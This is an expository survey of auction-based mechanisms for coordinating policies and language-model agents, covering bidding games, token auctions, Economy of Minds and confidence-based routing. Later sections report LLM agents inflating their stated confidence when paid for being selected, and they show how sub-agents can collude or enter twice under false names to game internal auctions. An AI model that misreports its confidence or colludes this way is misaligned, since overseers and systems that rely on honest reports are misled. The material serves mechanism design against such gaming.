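Budgets can also restrain advocates, because a high bid now leaves less to bid with later. *Richman Games*, by Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues, analysed board games in which two players bid for each move instead of taking turns. The games are named after David Richman. In the version that later work built on, the higher bidder moves and pays its bid to the other player.

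Suppose the players move a token along the arrows of a graph, their budgets add up to 1, and one player wants the token to reach a target. Every position has a threshold. With a budget above it, the player can force the token to the target whatever the opponent does, and with a budget below it, the opponent can prevent this. The threshold is 0 at the target and 1 where the target is out of reach. Everywhere else it is

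T(v) = ½ · [ T(v⁺) + T(v⁻) ]

where v⁺ and v⁻ are the next positions with the highest and lowest thresholds. The player should bid half the difference between those two. If it wins, it moves to v⁻ and has paid exactly what the lower threshold frees up. If it loses, it receives at least its own bid, which is enough even at v⁺. Either way its budget stays above the threshold.

Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023), in *Auction-Based Scheduling*, adapted these games to combine two policies that different people might build separately. In one of their examples, recast here as a building, a robot enters the left or right corridor and then one of that corridor's two rooms. Policy 1 succeeds if the robot ends up in room C, D or G, and policy 2 succeeds if it ends up in D or F.

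| Position | Rooms ahead | Threshold for policy 1 | Threshold for policy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entrance | all four | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Left corridor | C, D | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right corridor | F, G | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The thresholds at the entrance add up to 3/4, so a total budget of 1 can cover both. Suppose policy 1 gets 0.4 and policy 2 gets 0.6. Policy 1 bids 0.25 at the entrance, while policy 2 bids 0 because both corridors are equally good for it. Policy 1 wins, the robot turns left, and policy 1 pays its bid to policy 2, which now has 0.85. Policy 2 then bids 0.5 in the corridor and picks room D, the only room that satisfies both objectives.

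If policy 2 were hostile, it might bid 0.3 at the entrance to send the robot right. Policy 1 would then have 0.7 against 0.3, enough to win the next auction and pick G. A fixed order of turns gives no such protection, because if policy 2 chose the corridor and policy 1 the room, policy 1 could always choose C or G and leave policy 2 with nothing.

Avni and colleagues prove that two policies can each be guaranteed to succeed against any partner if and only if their thresholds at the start add up to less than 1. On a small grid with two targets, the thresholds were 0.75 and 0.125, which met this condition. Moving one target raised the first threshold to 0.875, which brought the sum to exactly 1, so the condition no longer held. The policy for the other target did not have to change.

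Most designers don't need protection against every possible partner. Suppose room C satisfied neither policy. Each policy would then need more than half the budget at the entrance, because a hostile partner could steer the robot into C. A partner pursuing its own goal would never do that. If each policy is designed on that assumption, it can ignore C, and both thresholds fall to 1/4. Avni and colleagues prove that this assumption is always enough when each policy has a place to reach, some path satisfies both, and no position has more than two exits. With more exits, it can fail, and the policies may then need an explicit contract about which places to avoid.

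None of this requires honest bids, because a policy's guarantee depends on its own budget and the map, not on what its partner's bids mean. But the method handles only goals that are either met or not, and it needs an accurate map. It also can't be used to decide whether a valuable goal should override a trivial one.

A goal can also be endless, such as returning repeatedly to a charging station. *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* (2017) studies such goals. If every place can be reached from every other, any budget above zero is enough for a policy to keep returning to the station.

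Who receives the payments matters more when the robot collects rewards indefinitely and is scored on their average. *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games* (2019) shows that when players pay each other, the average depends only on the graph, so a larger starting budget gives no lasting advantage. When they pay a bank, the average also depends on the ratio of the starting budgets, so a designer who wants budgets to express permanent priorities should use a bank.

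With three policies, whether one of them can win can depend on how the other two divide their coins, so no single number can serve as its threshold. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) gives an example in which the first player has 3 of 11 coins and needs to win one of two auctions. The winner of an auction splits its payment equally between the other two players. If the opponents hold 4 coins each, one can bid 4 and win, which leaves the first player with 5 coins, the winner with 0 and the other opponent with 6. The other opponent then bids 6 and wins the second auction. If one opponent holds all 8 coins instead, the first player can win with the same 3 coins.

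Avni and Murra prove that even when budgets are in whole coins, if there is a fixed order for breaking ties and rounding payments, either a given group of players can force its goal or the rest can prevent it. This lets a designer check, for each of several policies, that it can succeed even if all the others work against it. Deciding which side wins is PSPACE-hard even when budgets are small, so probably no efficient general method exists.

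### Replacing the budget with a penalty

Shabadi and Mallik wanted a robot to handle many goals that come and go, without a map of its world. Their policies have no budgets. Every few steps, each policy submits a bid b between 0 and a maximum β, and the highest bidder controls the robot until the next auction. A bid reduces the policy's training reward by ρ · b, where ρ is a penalty rate between 0 and 1, and nobody receives the amount deducted.

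What a policy stands to gain by winning is its control gain G, which, as described earlier, assumes the worst possible winner if it loses. The calculation includes what the policy expects to earn later when every policy follows its equilibrium strategy. This removes, at least on paper, the assumption in W-learning that an advocate will be in charge from the next step on. If P is the probability of winning, a policy gains the following from a bid:

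- Winner-pays: P · (G − ρb)
- All-pay: P · G − ρb

Suppose seven cats are in one corner and an eighth is in the opposite corner. Each of the seven has a large control gain because the eighth might win, even if another of the seven almost certainly will. G is therefore an upper limit on what a policy has at stake rather than an estimate. The policies in the experiments learn from actual wins and losses, so their bids can reflect which policies usually win.

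### Does the neediest policy win?

The first theorem concerns winner-pays auctions with whole-number bids. If the highest possible bid costs more than any policy's control gain, and the largest control gain exceeds every other by more than ρ, then the policy with the largest gain wins in every equilibrium where no policy randomises its bids.

Suppose two policies have gains of 0.5 and 0.3, the penalty rate is 0.1 and bids go up to 6. If the second policy won with a bid of 2, the first could bid 3, for a penalty of 0.3 and a net gain of 0.2. The second policy couldn't profitably respond, since the penalty for a winning bid of 3 would equal its entire gain. The first condition ensures that there is always room for a higher bid, and the second condition ensures that bidding one more unit is worthwhile.

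All-pay auctions have no equilibrium with fixed bids. A policy that is sure to lose should bid 0 to avoid the cost. The winner should then bid barely more than 0, which gives the loser a reason to outbid it. The second theorem covers three or more policies whose two largest control gains, G₁ and G₂, differ from each other and from the rest. In the only equilibrium, the neediest policy bids a random amount between 0 and G₂/ρ. The runner-up sometimes bids 0 and otherwise bids at random in the same range, and all the others bid 0. The neediest policy wins with probability

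1 − G₂ / (2G₁)

With gains of 10 and 5, this is 75%. With 10 and 9, it is 55%, not much better than a coin toss, although the choice then matters little.

The auction can favour the same goal as a common scheduling rule for robots with deadlines, which is to serve the goal with the least slack (the time left before the deadline minus the travel time). Shabadi and Mallik consider goals that don't move, where the penalty for missing a deadline is larger than the reward for reaching any goal. If exactly one goal will expire unless the robot turns to it now, that goal has the largest control gain. It is certain to win under winner-pays if ρ is small enough, and is the most likely to win under all-pay.

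### Cats and alien ships

In their main experiment, Shabadi and Mallik simulated a robot on a 30 × 30 grid with eight moving cats. Requests expired after 200 steps, and the score was the number of requests served minus the number expired. The robot held an auction every five steps. They also ran experiments on two Atari games, Assault and Air-Raid, with a separate policy for each enemy ship. They trained all the bidding policies with PPO. The table gives the average over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

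| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-Raid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-pay | 72.52 (4.23) | 576.64 (43.19) | 3870.45 (76.72) |
| Winner-pays | 49.44 (4.19) | 556.05 (29.23) | 3902.55 (90.44) |
| Single PPO policy, urgency-weighted | 51.78 (14.31) | not tested | not tested |
| Single PPO policy, plain rewards | −51.59 (5.33) | 358.60 (25.99) | 3549.33 (1170.14) |
| Deep W-learning | −10.27 (2.38) | 310.80 (159.54) | 2438.38 (625.97) |

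Deep W-learning is a recent version of Humphrys's method that uses neural networks. The urgency-weighted policy learns from a reward that gives each cat more weight as its deadline approaches, so a cat with one step left counts four times as much as a cat with four steps left. The reward also includes a bonus for moving closer to each cat. This policy scored about as well as the winner-pays auction, while single policies with a distance bonus for only the nearest cat or only the cat closest to its deadline averaged −14.15 and −47.62. Only the all-pay auction clearly beats the urgency-weighted policy, but without that baseline both auctions would have looked far better than central control. In Air-Raid, the single policy's results vary so much between runs that the auctions' lead of about 350 points is weak evidence.

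The theorems don't explain these results. They favour winner-pays because the neediest policy always wins under it, whereas under all-pay that policy wins only more often than not. In Cat Feeder, all-pay did much better. A possible reason is that a losing bid carries no penalty under winner-pays, so training doesn't push a policy to lower a bid that isn't winning. Under all-pay every needless bid is penalised, and the policies did learn to keep most of their bids low.

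The theorems also don't cover the experiment's settings. With a penalty rate of 0.1 and a maximum bid of 6, the largest possible penalty is 0.6. Feeding a cat adds 50 to the reward, losing one subtracts 50, and even moving one square closer adds 0.6 in training. Control was therefore often worth far more than the largest penalty, which violates the first theorem's first condition. With 50 at stake for the runner-up, the all-pay equilibrium would require bids of up to 500. If several policies have this much to gain, they can all bid 6, and the tie is broken at random.

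Removing the penalty makes such ties more likely. Without it, all the policies overbid and performance fell. The bids carry useful information, at least in Cat Feeder. When Shabadi and Mallik allowed only one bid level, which makes control nearly random, the policies performed poorly.

In Assault, the policies usually bid 0, and control of the launcher passed between them almost at random. Yet the auction scored 556, against 359 for the single policy. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that the gain may come mainly from giving each ship its own policy and reward. The result supports splitting up the task but provides little evidence about auctions.

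Another test raises doubts about how much the policies used their knowledge of one another. In principle, a policy should bid low when the others would move in the direction it wants, so it needs to see the other cats. Under all-pay, policies that saw only their own cat scored 67.55, not far below the 72.52 scored with full information. Under winner-pays, they scored 55.80, which is higher than with full information. A bid based on distance and deadline alone seems to give most of the benefit.

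New goals are easy to add. Shabadi and Mallik trained with eight cats and then added copies of the policy for more cats without further training. On average, the robot served the least-served cat 8.2 times per episode with eight cats and still 4.1 times with fourteen, in episodes of the same length.

In a harder version, the cats had priorities from 1 to 4 and the robot had a battery. The charging policy could bid only when the remaining charge was close to what the robot needed to reach a station. Once the battery was half empty, the system added 2 to any bid from the charging policy but made it pay only the original bid. With the all-pay auction, the robot earned an average of 194.56 priority points and ran out of power 0.07 times. With a single policy, it averaged 111.86 points and ran out 3.81 times. However, that single policy learned from a plain sum of rewards, without the urgency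 weights used by the best single policy in the simpler version.

Priority had little effect on which cats the robot fed. Under the auction, it fed the highest-priority cats 20.23 times on average and the lowest-priority cats 17.45 times, although feeding a highest-priority cat earned four times the reward. The robot may have had time to feed almost every cat, or bids from 0 to 6 may have been too coarse to distinguish a reward of 80 from one of 20.

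### How truthful are the bids?

Shabadi and Mallik write that their penalty "implements truthful bidding", meaning that a policy bids high only if the expected reward outweighs the penalty. This is much weaker than truthfulness in Vickrey's or Groves's sense.

In the example with gains of 0.5 and 0.3, a truthful bid for the first policy would be 5, the bid at which it would break even by winning. In equilibrium it can win with 3, because it only has to beat its rival. If the rival's gain fell to 0.1, the first policy could win with an even lower bid, although its own gain hadn't changed. Under all-pay rules the bids are random, so a single bid reveals even less. An observer can see which policy is in control, and it is probably one of those with more to gain, but can't tell from the bids how large its gain is or compare its gains between two moments.

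The theorems also apply to one auction at a time, with later values taken as given, and to policies that have reached an equilibrium. If each policy's control gain were fixed, charging the winner the second-highest bid would make truthful bidding a dominant strategy within a single auction. But with more than two policies, a policy's gain depends on which other policy would win in its place, which was the original difficulty with selling control.

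An auction may choose actions well enough if the policy with the most at stake tends to win. The designer doesn't need exact values to send the robot to a cat that is about to leave. Problems arise when several policies with less at stake would benefit from the same action, as in the earlier case of a lone cat with 5 at stake and a group of four with 3 each. None of the four policies can profitably bid more than its own 3 is worth, even though its win would also help the other three.

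An arbitrator that added up values would compare 12 with 5 and go to the four cats, if the sub-agents reported their values honestly and on a common scale. Shabadi and Mallik plan to account for "group urgencies" and mention majority voting as one possible method. A vote would also send the robot to the four cats, but it would do so even if the lone cat had 50 at stake.

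## Language-model agents that bid for the right to act

When policies compete to steer a robot, one wins, and the others' chosen moves are not carried out unless they match the winner's. Language models can share control more evenly. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Two models can therefore write a text together by mixing their probabilities, weighted by their bids.

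### Bidding for the next word

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, designed a "token auction" of this kind for advertisers. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid, and the auction draws the next token from the mixture

q(t) = Σ bᵢ · pᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ

where bᵢ is advertiser i's bid and pᵢ(t) is the probability its model gives to token t. They tried it on a version of Google's Bard model, with one prompt for a fictitious airline and another for a fictitious resort. When the airline's share of the bids was between 0.4 and 0.75, the text advertised both. Two competing hotels, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, were harder to combine. At equal or nearly equal bids, the text advertised a "Gamma Resort" or a "Beta Hotel", neither of which exists. A compromise on each word isn't always a compromise on the whole text.

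Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers one mixture to another if every token's probability is closer to the one its own model assigns, without overshooting. They don't assume that the advertiser can put a value on every possible mixture, so there is no true valuation for its bid to match. They require that the auction always charge an advertiser more for a better mixture, and that rivals' bids not affect which of any two bids would get it the better mixture. They prove that any auction that meets both requirements is equivalent to one in which a higher bid always brings a mixture at least as good.

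The formula above has this property, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't. Suppose one advertiser's model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other's gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With equal bids, the logarithmic average gives the first token a probability of 0.56, although both models give it 0.5. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero therefore moves the probabilities of the second and third tokens closer to those its own model gives, but moves the probability of the first token further away.

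The payment rule adapts Vickrey's. Suppose an advertiser's model gives "fly" a probability of 0.9 and "stay" 0.1, and a rival's model gives the reverse. If both bid 1, the mixture gives each word a probability of 0.5. The auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is below 0.5 and "stay" otherwise.

- If the number is 0.05, "fly" would have appeared even if the advertiser had bid nothing, so it pays nothing.
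- If the number is 0.4, the advertiser needed a bid of at least 0.6 to get "fly", so it pays 0.6.
- If the number is 0.7, the word is "stay" and the advertiser pays nothing.

If getting "fly" instead of "stay" is worth a fixed amount to the advertiser, bidding that amount is a dominant strategy for this one word, for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

The guarantee covers only the bid, and in a simple case an advertiser can easily gain by misreporting its model. Dütting and colleagues assume that the designer has access to the true models, and they consider it implausible that misreporting a model's probabilities would be useful. Suppose the advertiser wants "fly" 70% of the time, its rival wants it 30% of the time, and both bid 1. With honest models, "fly" has a probability of 0.5. If the advertiser instead submits a model that always writes "fly", the probability rises to 0.65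 and the advertiser pays 0.14 on average. To get 0.65 with its honest model, it would have to bid 7 and pay 0.48 on average. Exaggerating over a whole text is harder, but the Bard models differed only in their prompts, so an advertiser could try it by writing a pushier prompt.

### Selling the whole state or parts of it

A token auction mixes what the models would write next, but it doesn't reward an agent for work that another agent builds on. Two kinds of market do reward that work. In what Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a "deep market", such as the Hayek machine, agents trade the whole state, while in their "wide market" they trade separate goods within it.

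With language models, the state could be a shared text. In a deep market, an agent would buy the text, add a reasoning step and sell the result, and human feedback would determine the final reward. In a wide market, an agent would buy only the right to read part of the text. If an answer drew on two of five notes, a wide market would pay whoever wrote those two, whereas a deep market pays whoever acted last.

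An agent has to read a note to know what it is worth, but once it has read the note, it has no reason to pay for it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that the agent could have another language model read the note and place the bid, and that the system could then delete that model's context so that it keeps nothing from the note.

Once prices in a wide market balance supply and demand, each agent transforms only the goods it owns, and the new state is the sum of the results. Dividing the state this way is natural for a quantity such as iron ore, but harder when agents see only part of the situation, because they bid on what they observe and it isn't obvious which part of the real state they have bought. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave this problem open and report no experiments.

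### Prices and gradients

They also point out that prices in such a market resemble the gradients that train neural networks. Suppose a miller makes 2 bags of flour from a sack of wheat, a baker makes 3 loaves from a bag, and a customer pays 5 for a loaf. The baker can then pay up to 3 × 5 = 15 for a bag, and the miller up to 2 × 15 = 30 for a sack.

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, multiplies the same numbers. It works backwards from the final result to find how much that result would change if an earlier quantity changed slightly. Here, that is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 per sack of wheat. John Wentworth drew this comparison in 2018 for a single chain of producers, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend it to many goods. To set its offer for an input, an agent multiplies the price of each of its outputs by the extra output that one more unit of the input would yield,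 then adds up the results.

The resemblance extends to learning. If the miller improves the mill to get 2.1 bags from a sack instead of 2, profit rises by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 per sack, and the value of the bread rises by the same amount, 0.1 × 3 × 5 = 1.5. So a miller who adjusts the mill to increase profit makes the same adjustments backpropagation would, and needs to know only the price of flour.

This works only if prices have settled and the miller takes them as given. A lone miller who could push up the price of flour would gain from doing so even if no more bread were made. Prices also measure only the value of small changes, so they are a poor guide to the value of replacing the mill with something quite different. The customer's 5 comes from outside the market, so the market passes a goal back along the chain but doesn't supply one. A further problem with language-model agents is that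 a prompt is not a number that one can increase slightly.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market can carry out the same computation as any neural network of a common type. Their proof gives money only to agents that already match the network's layers, so it doesn't show that trading would find those agents. They acknowledge that trying out one agent after another is less efficient than following gradients.

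### How *Economy of Minds* works

*Economy of Minds* is a deep market that learns by trying out agents, but a language model writes the new ones, so the trials are far from blind. All the agents share one frozen model and differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each step of a task goes as follows:

1. The system runs every agent's wake-up prompt on the current situation, and the model answers yes or no.
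2. Among the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid wins.
3. The winner's action prompt produces an action, and the winner collects any reward.
4. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner in a task pays "the house", so its payment leaves the economy.

The system removes agents that run out of money. If this happens during a task, it restores the survivors' earlier balances and replays the task without the bankrupt agents. Every agent also pays rent at regular intervals, so those that never act eventually go bankrupt. To replace the removed agents, the model either writes a variation on the richest agent's prompt or corrects the prompt of one that failed.

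The first time a new agent wakes up, it bids the highest bid among the other agents awake at that moment, plus a small random premium. As in Kwee and colleagues' version of the Hayek machine, the newcomer outbids the others so that it gets a trial. It keeps this bid for the rest of its life.

Suppose an agent that carries out one step of a calculation bids 4, and the next winner, which checks the result, pays that agent 6. A newcomer with the same skill bids 4.1 and makes 1.9 each time it wins. As the newcomer gets richer, the system makes variations of it, which bid slightly more. Bids rise until they are close to 6, when another newcomer would lose money by outbidding the others.

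### Do the surviving bids approach the true value?

A theorem in *Economy of Minds* makes this argument precise. For a situation x that keeps coming up, let V*(x) be the most that any agent able to act there could expect from winning, counting both its reward and the next winner's payment. Let β(x) be the highest bid among the agents that go on winning there forever. Then

V*(x) − ε ≤ β(x) ≤ V*(x)

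where ε is the largest premium a newcomer can add. The upper limit holds for the reason Baum gave, that agents which bid too much eventually go bankrupt. The lower limit holds because each good newcomer that enters at a profit has some chance of never going bankrupt, so with endless chances one of them eventually survives.

The theorem assumes that payoffs are bounded and don't drift, and that the model has some chance of writing a nearly optimal agent whenever bids are too low. The assumption about drift is hard to satisfy, because an agent's payoff includes the next winner's bid, which changes as the population changes. In tasks with a fixed last step, bids could settle at that step first and then at earlier ones, as in the proof by Chang and colleagues. Even then, V*(x) depends on what later agents bid, so it can be well below the Q-value if those agents use the state badly.

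Frozen bids also let an agent survive while overpaying in some situations. Suppose an agent bids 5 and wins equally often in two situations, where winning is worth 8 and 3. It loses 2 each time it wins in the second situation, but it survives because it makes 0.5 on average. The proof doesn't cover this case because it includes only an agent's gains and losses in one situation. The paper does acknowledge that each bid averages over the occasions on which the agent wins. An agent can avoid the problem by evolving a more selective wake-up prompt.

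Within a task, frozen bids rank the agents in a fixed order, and newer agents tend to rank above the older ones they woke up with. The situation affects which agent acts only through the yes-or-no wake-up prompts. This is closer to a strict hierarchy of behaviours than to the landmark-seeking robot, where the Pilot's bid rose as an obstacle came near. The bids matter more for deciding which agents survive. Another theorem in the paper limits how far the economy can fall short of a perfect coordinator, but it assumes that each agent has a separate bid for every situation and that each bid converges to the Q-value, so it doesn't cover agents with a single frozen bid.

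### Five tasks

The experiments mostly use agents that can do only part of the job. In the MATH benchmark of competition problems, each initial agent plans, executes or verifies one step, and may write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time. In the finance task, which asks questions about company filings, each agent has one of four tools. The other tasks are answering open-ended science questions, fitting 24 neural-network computations onto a chip, and improving a program that sends data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible.

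| Task | *Economy of Minds* | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0%, up from 15.9% | one unrestricted agent 51.9% |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1%, up from 4.2% | one unrestricted agent 44.3% |
| Finance | 60.0%, up from 45.0% | one agent with all tools 45.0%, debating agents 50.0%, GEA 50.0% |
| Science | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | GEA 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |
| Chip design, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | one unrestricted agent 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
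| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | OpenEvolve 930, best of repeated attempts 999 |

In GEA, unrestricted agents improve by sharing experience. DOSA is a specialised chip-design program that does not use a language model. OpenEvolve is a single coding agent that improves programs by evolution.

Another table in the paper shows that the 57.0% on MATH with Llama was the best run, and that the average was 43.9%. An average run did worse than the single unrestricted agent, whose officially published score is 51.9%. The average is still far above the 15.9% the agents started with, even though each agent could write only short passages.

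The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each. The economy's 10-point lead in finance amounts to two questions, and its best science score of 20% means four correct answers, compared with one. That science score is also the highest from several stages of training.

On chip design, the economy did about 9% better than a single agent with the same language model, so most of its advantage over DOSA seems to come from the language model. Its design was 37.5 times as good as DOSA's on the hardest computation, but worse than DOSA's on one of the eight computations listed in the appendix. Without being told about it, the agents repeatedly found an efficient pattern known to chip designers, which keeps partial sums in fast memory close to where the chip computes them.

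The clearest result is on data transfer, where the economy cut the program's cost from about 1,035 to 657 in 30 episodes. OpenEvolve, using the same language model, reached 930 in 300 iterations. Episodes and iterations aren't directly comparable, because an episode can involve more than 20 actions, but OpenEvolve took longer overall. The comparison with repeated attempts doesn't isolate the market's effect, because each episode of the economy starts from the last working program, while separate attempts can't build on one another.

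### How much does the auction contribute?

In the finance task, *Economy of Minds* also reports what happened without each part of the design:

| Version | Average | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variations on successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No new agents based on failures | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with all tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

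Removing the auction lowered the average by 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20. Without either source of new agents, the average fell below that of the single agent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts in response to success and failure. The auction may still help indirectly, since the system uses the money the auction moves to choose which prompts to copy.

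On MATH, changing the size of the payments made little difference. With ten times the rent, a fifth of the reward, or four times the reward, average accuracy stayed between 39.0% and 41.8%, compared with 43.9% for the original settings. These differences are small compared with the 13-point gap between the original system's average and its best run. The order of the training problems seems to matter more. Training from easy to hard ended at about 57% accuracy, and training from hard to easy ended at about 47%.

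In the science task, one family of executor agents produced nine of the eleven successful episodes. The founder's prompt had four general instructions, such as checking signs and units. After five generations, the prompt had eight, including comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. The executor had taken over checks that used to be the verifier's job, and some later tasks needed only a planner, an executor and an agent to write the answer. But the number of steps didn't fall steadily. An early task on superconducting circuits took ten steps, and so did a later pharmacology task.

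In the data-transfer task, agents learned to run lightweight checks before resource-intensive actions. The agent that requested evaluations had wasted several on changes that made no difference. Before requesting one, its descendants checked that the program would run and that the change was likely to improve the score.

### Can a generalist take over?

To test whether a generalist would win every auction and drive out the specialists, *Economy of Minds* added an agent with all four tools to the finance task. The generalist's family grew briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to one agent. Two families of specialists, one for searching company filings and one for searching the web, grew to between five and eight agents each.

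The paper attributes this to how the agents' prompts evolved. The filings specialist learned to avoid a few specific mistakes, such as confusing a company's total with the figure for one division. The generalist collected broad advice about breaking down questions, checking sources and keeping definitions consistent. The paper argues that this advice made the generalist careful across tasks but not outstanding at any of them.

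The rules of the task may also have helped the specialists. The generalist's prompt allowed only one tool call per turn, so on any turn it could do no more than a specialist with the right tool. Its wider access to tools would have been more useful if it could have completed several steps before selling the state, as the sub-agents of the Hayek machine could.

### When models state their own bids

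*Economy of Minds* also tried letting the language model write the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland did. The frozen bids worked best, although the paper gives no scores for the others. *Economy of Minds* links this result to the speculative bubbles that adjustable bids can produce. Language models may also misjudge their own chances of success, or exaggerate them when a high number brings a reward.

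Poor judgement is the main concern of Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, who auction the steps of a reasoning problem to different models. A planner splits the question into steps, and each model states how confident it is that it can solve a given step. Models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so the system first corrects the stated confidence using each model's record on similar problems. It then computes the bid

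b = p^γ − β · cost

where p is the corrected confidence, γ is at most 1 and makes differences between high confidences matter less, and β sets how much the designer cares about cost. Suppose γ is 1, one model has a corrected confidence of 0.8 and a cost of 0.6, and another has 0.7 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the first wins by 0.74 to 0.69. With β at 0.5, the second wins by 0.65 to 0.50.

On 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the auction scored 71.9%, compared with 68.1% for the stronger of its two models alone and 69.3% for the best competing method. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, it scored 93.3% against 89.5%, a difference of about one problem. It gained almost nothing on scientific programming, where it solved 44.4% of the subproblems, compared with 44.2% for the stronger model alone. *Agora* attributes this to the fact that the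 correction was learned from competitive programming, a different kind of task.

Nobody pays anything in this auction, and the models gain nothing by winning, so the correction addresses errors in their confidence rather than strategic bidding. If training rewarded the models for being chosen, they could learn to inflate their confidence, and a correction based on their old behaviour would no longer be accurate.

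In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents' reported confidence changes when they are paid for being selected. Six language-model agents proposed sources for each of 200 web queries, and the system selected the two with the highest reported confidence. The researchers first recorded each agent's proposal and confidence, then asked for the confidence again under different payment rules, with the proposal unchanged.

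| Payment rule | Average change in reported confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No incentive | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score isn't enough to prevent exaggeration because it penalizes small exaggerations very little. Under the quadratic rule, overstating a probability by 0.1 adds an average penalty of only 0.01, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit at once. An agent just below the cutoff therefore gains by exaggerating unless accuracy is weighted very heavily, and even then some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain.

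One remedy is to subtract the benefit of being selected from the agent's payment, so that only accuracy counts. Zhou and colleagues add a version of Clarke's charge. If an agent with a 50% chance of being right exaggerates and displaces one that reports 60%, it pays 0.6 and receives 1 only if it is right, so it loses 0.1 on average. The system needs to check only a random sample of proposals, as long as it divides each reward for being right by the chance of a check, as in the decision markets of Chen and colleagues.

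To test both remedies, they gave the agents a tool that lists the expected payoff of each possible report but leaves the choice to the model. With the benefit and the accuracy score alone, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6% without the tool. Help with the arithmetic seems to have made the agents better at exploiting a flawed rule. Subtracting the benefit reduced the figure to 2.1%, and adding the charge reduced it to 0.8%. But subtracting the benefit, the simpler remedy, selected the same agents as honest reports would have on 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% with the charge.

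Agents don't always exploit such rules fully. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies an agent that signals high or low confidence to a user who decides whether to delegate a task. Even when told its true chance of success, a language model signalled high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. Where the only equilibrium was to always signal high confidence, it did so 71.6% of the time. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a more direct test that uses money instead of confidence signals. Three agents with known values of 40, 65 and 90 take part in a sealed-bid auction, and the experimenter checks whether the winner bids 90.

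Zhou and colleagues prove that, with the charge and the subtraction in place, an honest report is an agent's only best response, whatever the others report. The proof assumes that agents care only about their average payment in the current round, that they don't collude, and that the system knows exactly what being selected is worth. The researchers tested a 5% error in that worth in simulations where each agent chose the report with the highest calculated payoff. The full mechanism then selected the same agents as honest reports would have in only 46.5% of cases, and the simpler remedy did so in about 15%. In an economy where winners earn income from later winners' payments, the benefit of being selected changes with the population, so a designer would struggle to estimate it to within 5%.

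## How sub-agents can game an internal auction

Payments can stop a sub-agent from exaggerating as long as it acts alone, under one name and in a single auction. They work less well if two sub-agents coordinate their reports, if one sub-agent enters twice, or if what it pays in one auction limits what it can bid in later ones. Simple arithmetic can demonstrate some of these attacks. Others have appeared in experiments with learning bidders that nobody had programmed to use them.

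### Two advocates agree on a lie

If the three advocates in the earlier table report their values honestly, VCG chooses Y, which is worth 7 to S1, 6 to S2 and 5 to S3. Suppose S2 and S3 each report 30 for Z, which is really worth 8 to S2 and 4 to S3. Z then wins with a total of 60, and neither of them pays anything because Z would still win if either one withdrew. Together they now get 12 instead of 11, while the true total for all three advocates drops from 18 to 12.

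| Reports | Action | S1 nets | S2 nets | S3 nets | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All honest | Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| S2 and S3 each report 30 for Z | Z | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| S1 enters twice, each copy reporting 20 for X | X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If S2 lied alone, it would pay 8 for Z and net nothing. S3's lie removes that charge. Once both are lying, neither gains by going back to the truth. But S3 ends up with 1 less than when everyone was honest, so it will only agree if S2 gives it something in return, such as currency or a favour in a later auction. Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom discussed this kind of collusion in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006), which considers why Vickrey's design is rarely used.

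One defence is to treat S2 and S3 as a single bidder and charge them together for S1's loss. Without them, S1 would get 10 from X. If they are honest, S1 gets 7 from Y, so the pair pays 3 and nets 8. If they lie, S1 gets nothing, so they pay 10 and net 2. But the designer has to know which sub-agents are colluding. An innocent pair treated this way would also pay 3 instead of nothing, and if the split depended on their reports, each would have a reason to shift the charge to the other. The collusion-proof payments of Csóka, Liu and colleagues don't require the designer to identify the group, but they require probabilities for what each sub-agent might report.

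### One sub-agent under two names

S1 doesn't need a partner if it can enter the auction twice. Suppose each copy reports 20 for X and nothing for the other actions. X wins with 40. If either copy were removed, X would still win by 20 to 12, so neither copy pays and S1 nets 10. If S1 had entered only once and reported 20, it would have paid 12.

Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied such "false-name bids" in online auctions. They proved in 2004 that no auction for bundles of goods can both remove the incentive to make these bids and always reach an efficient outcome.

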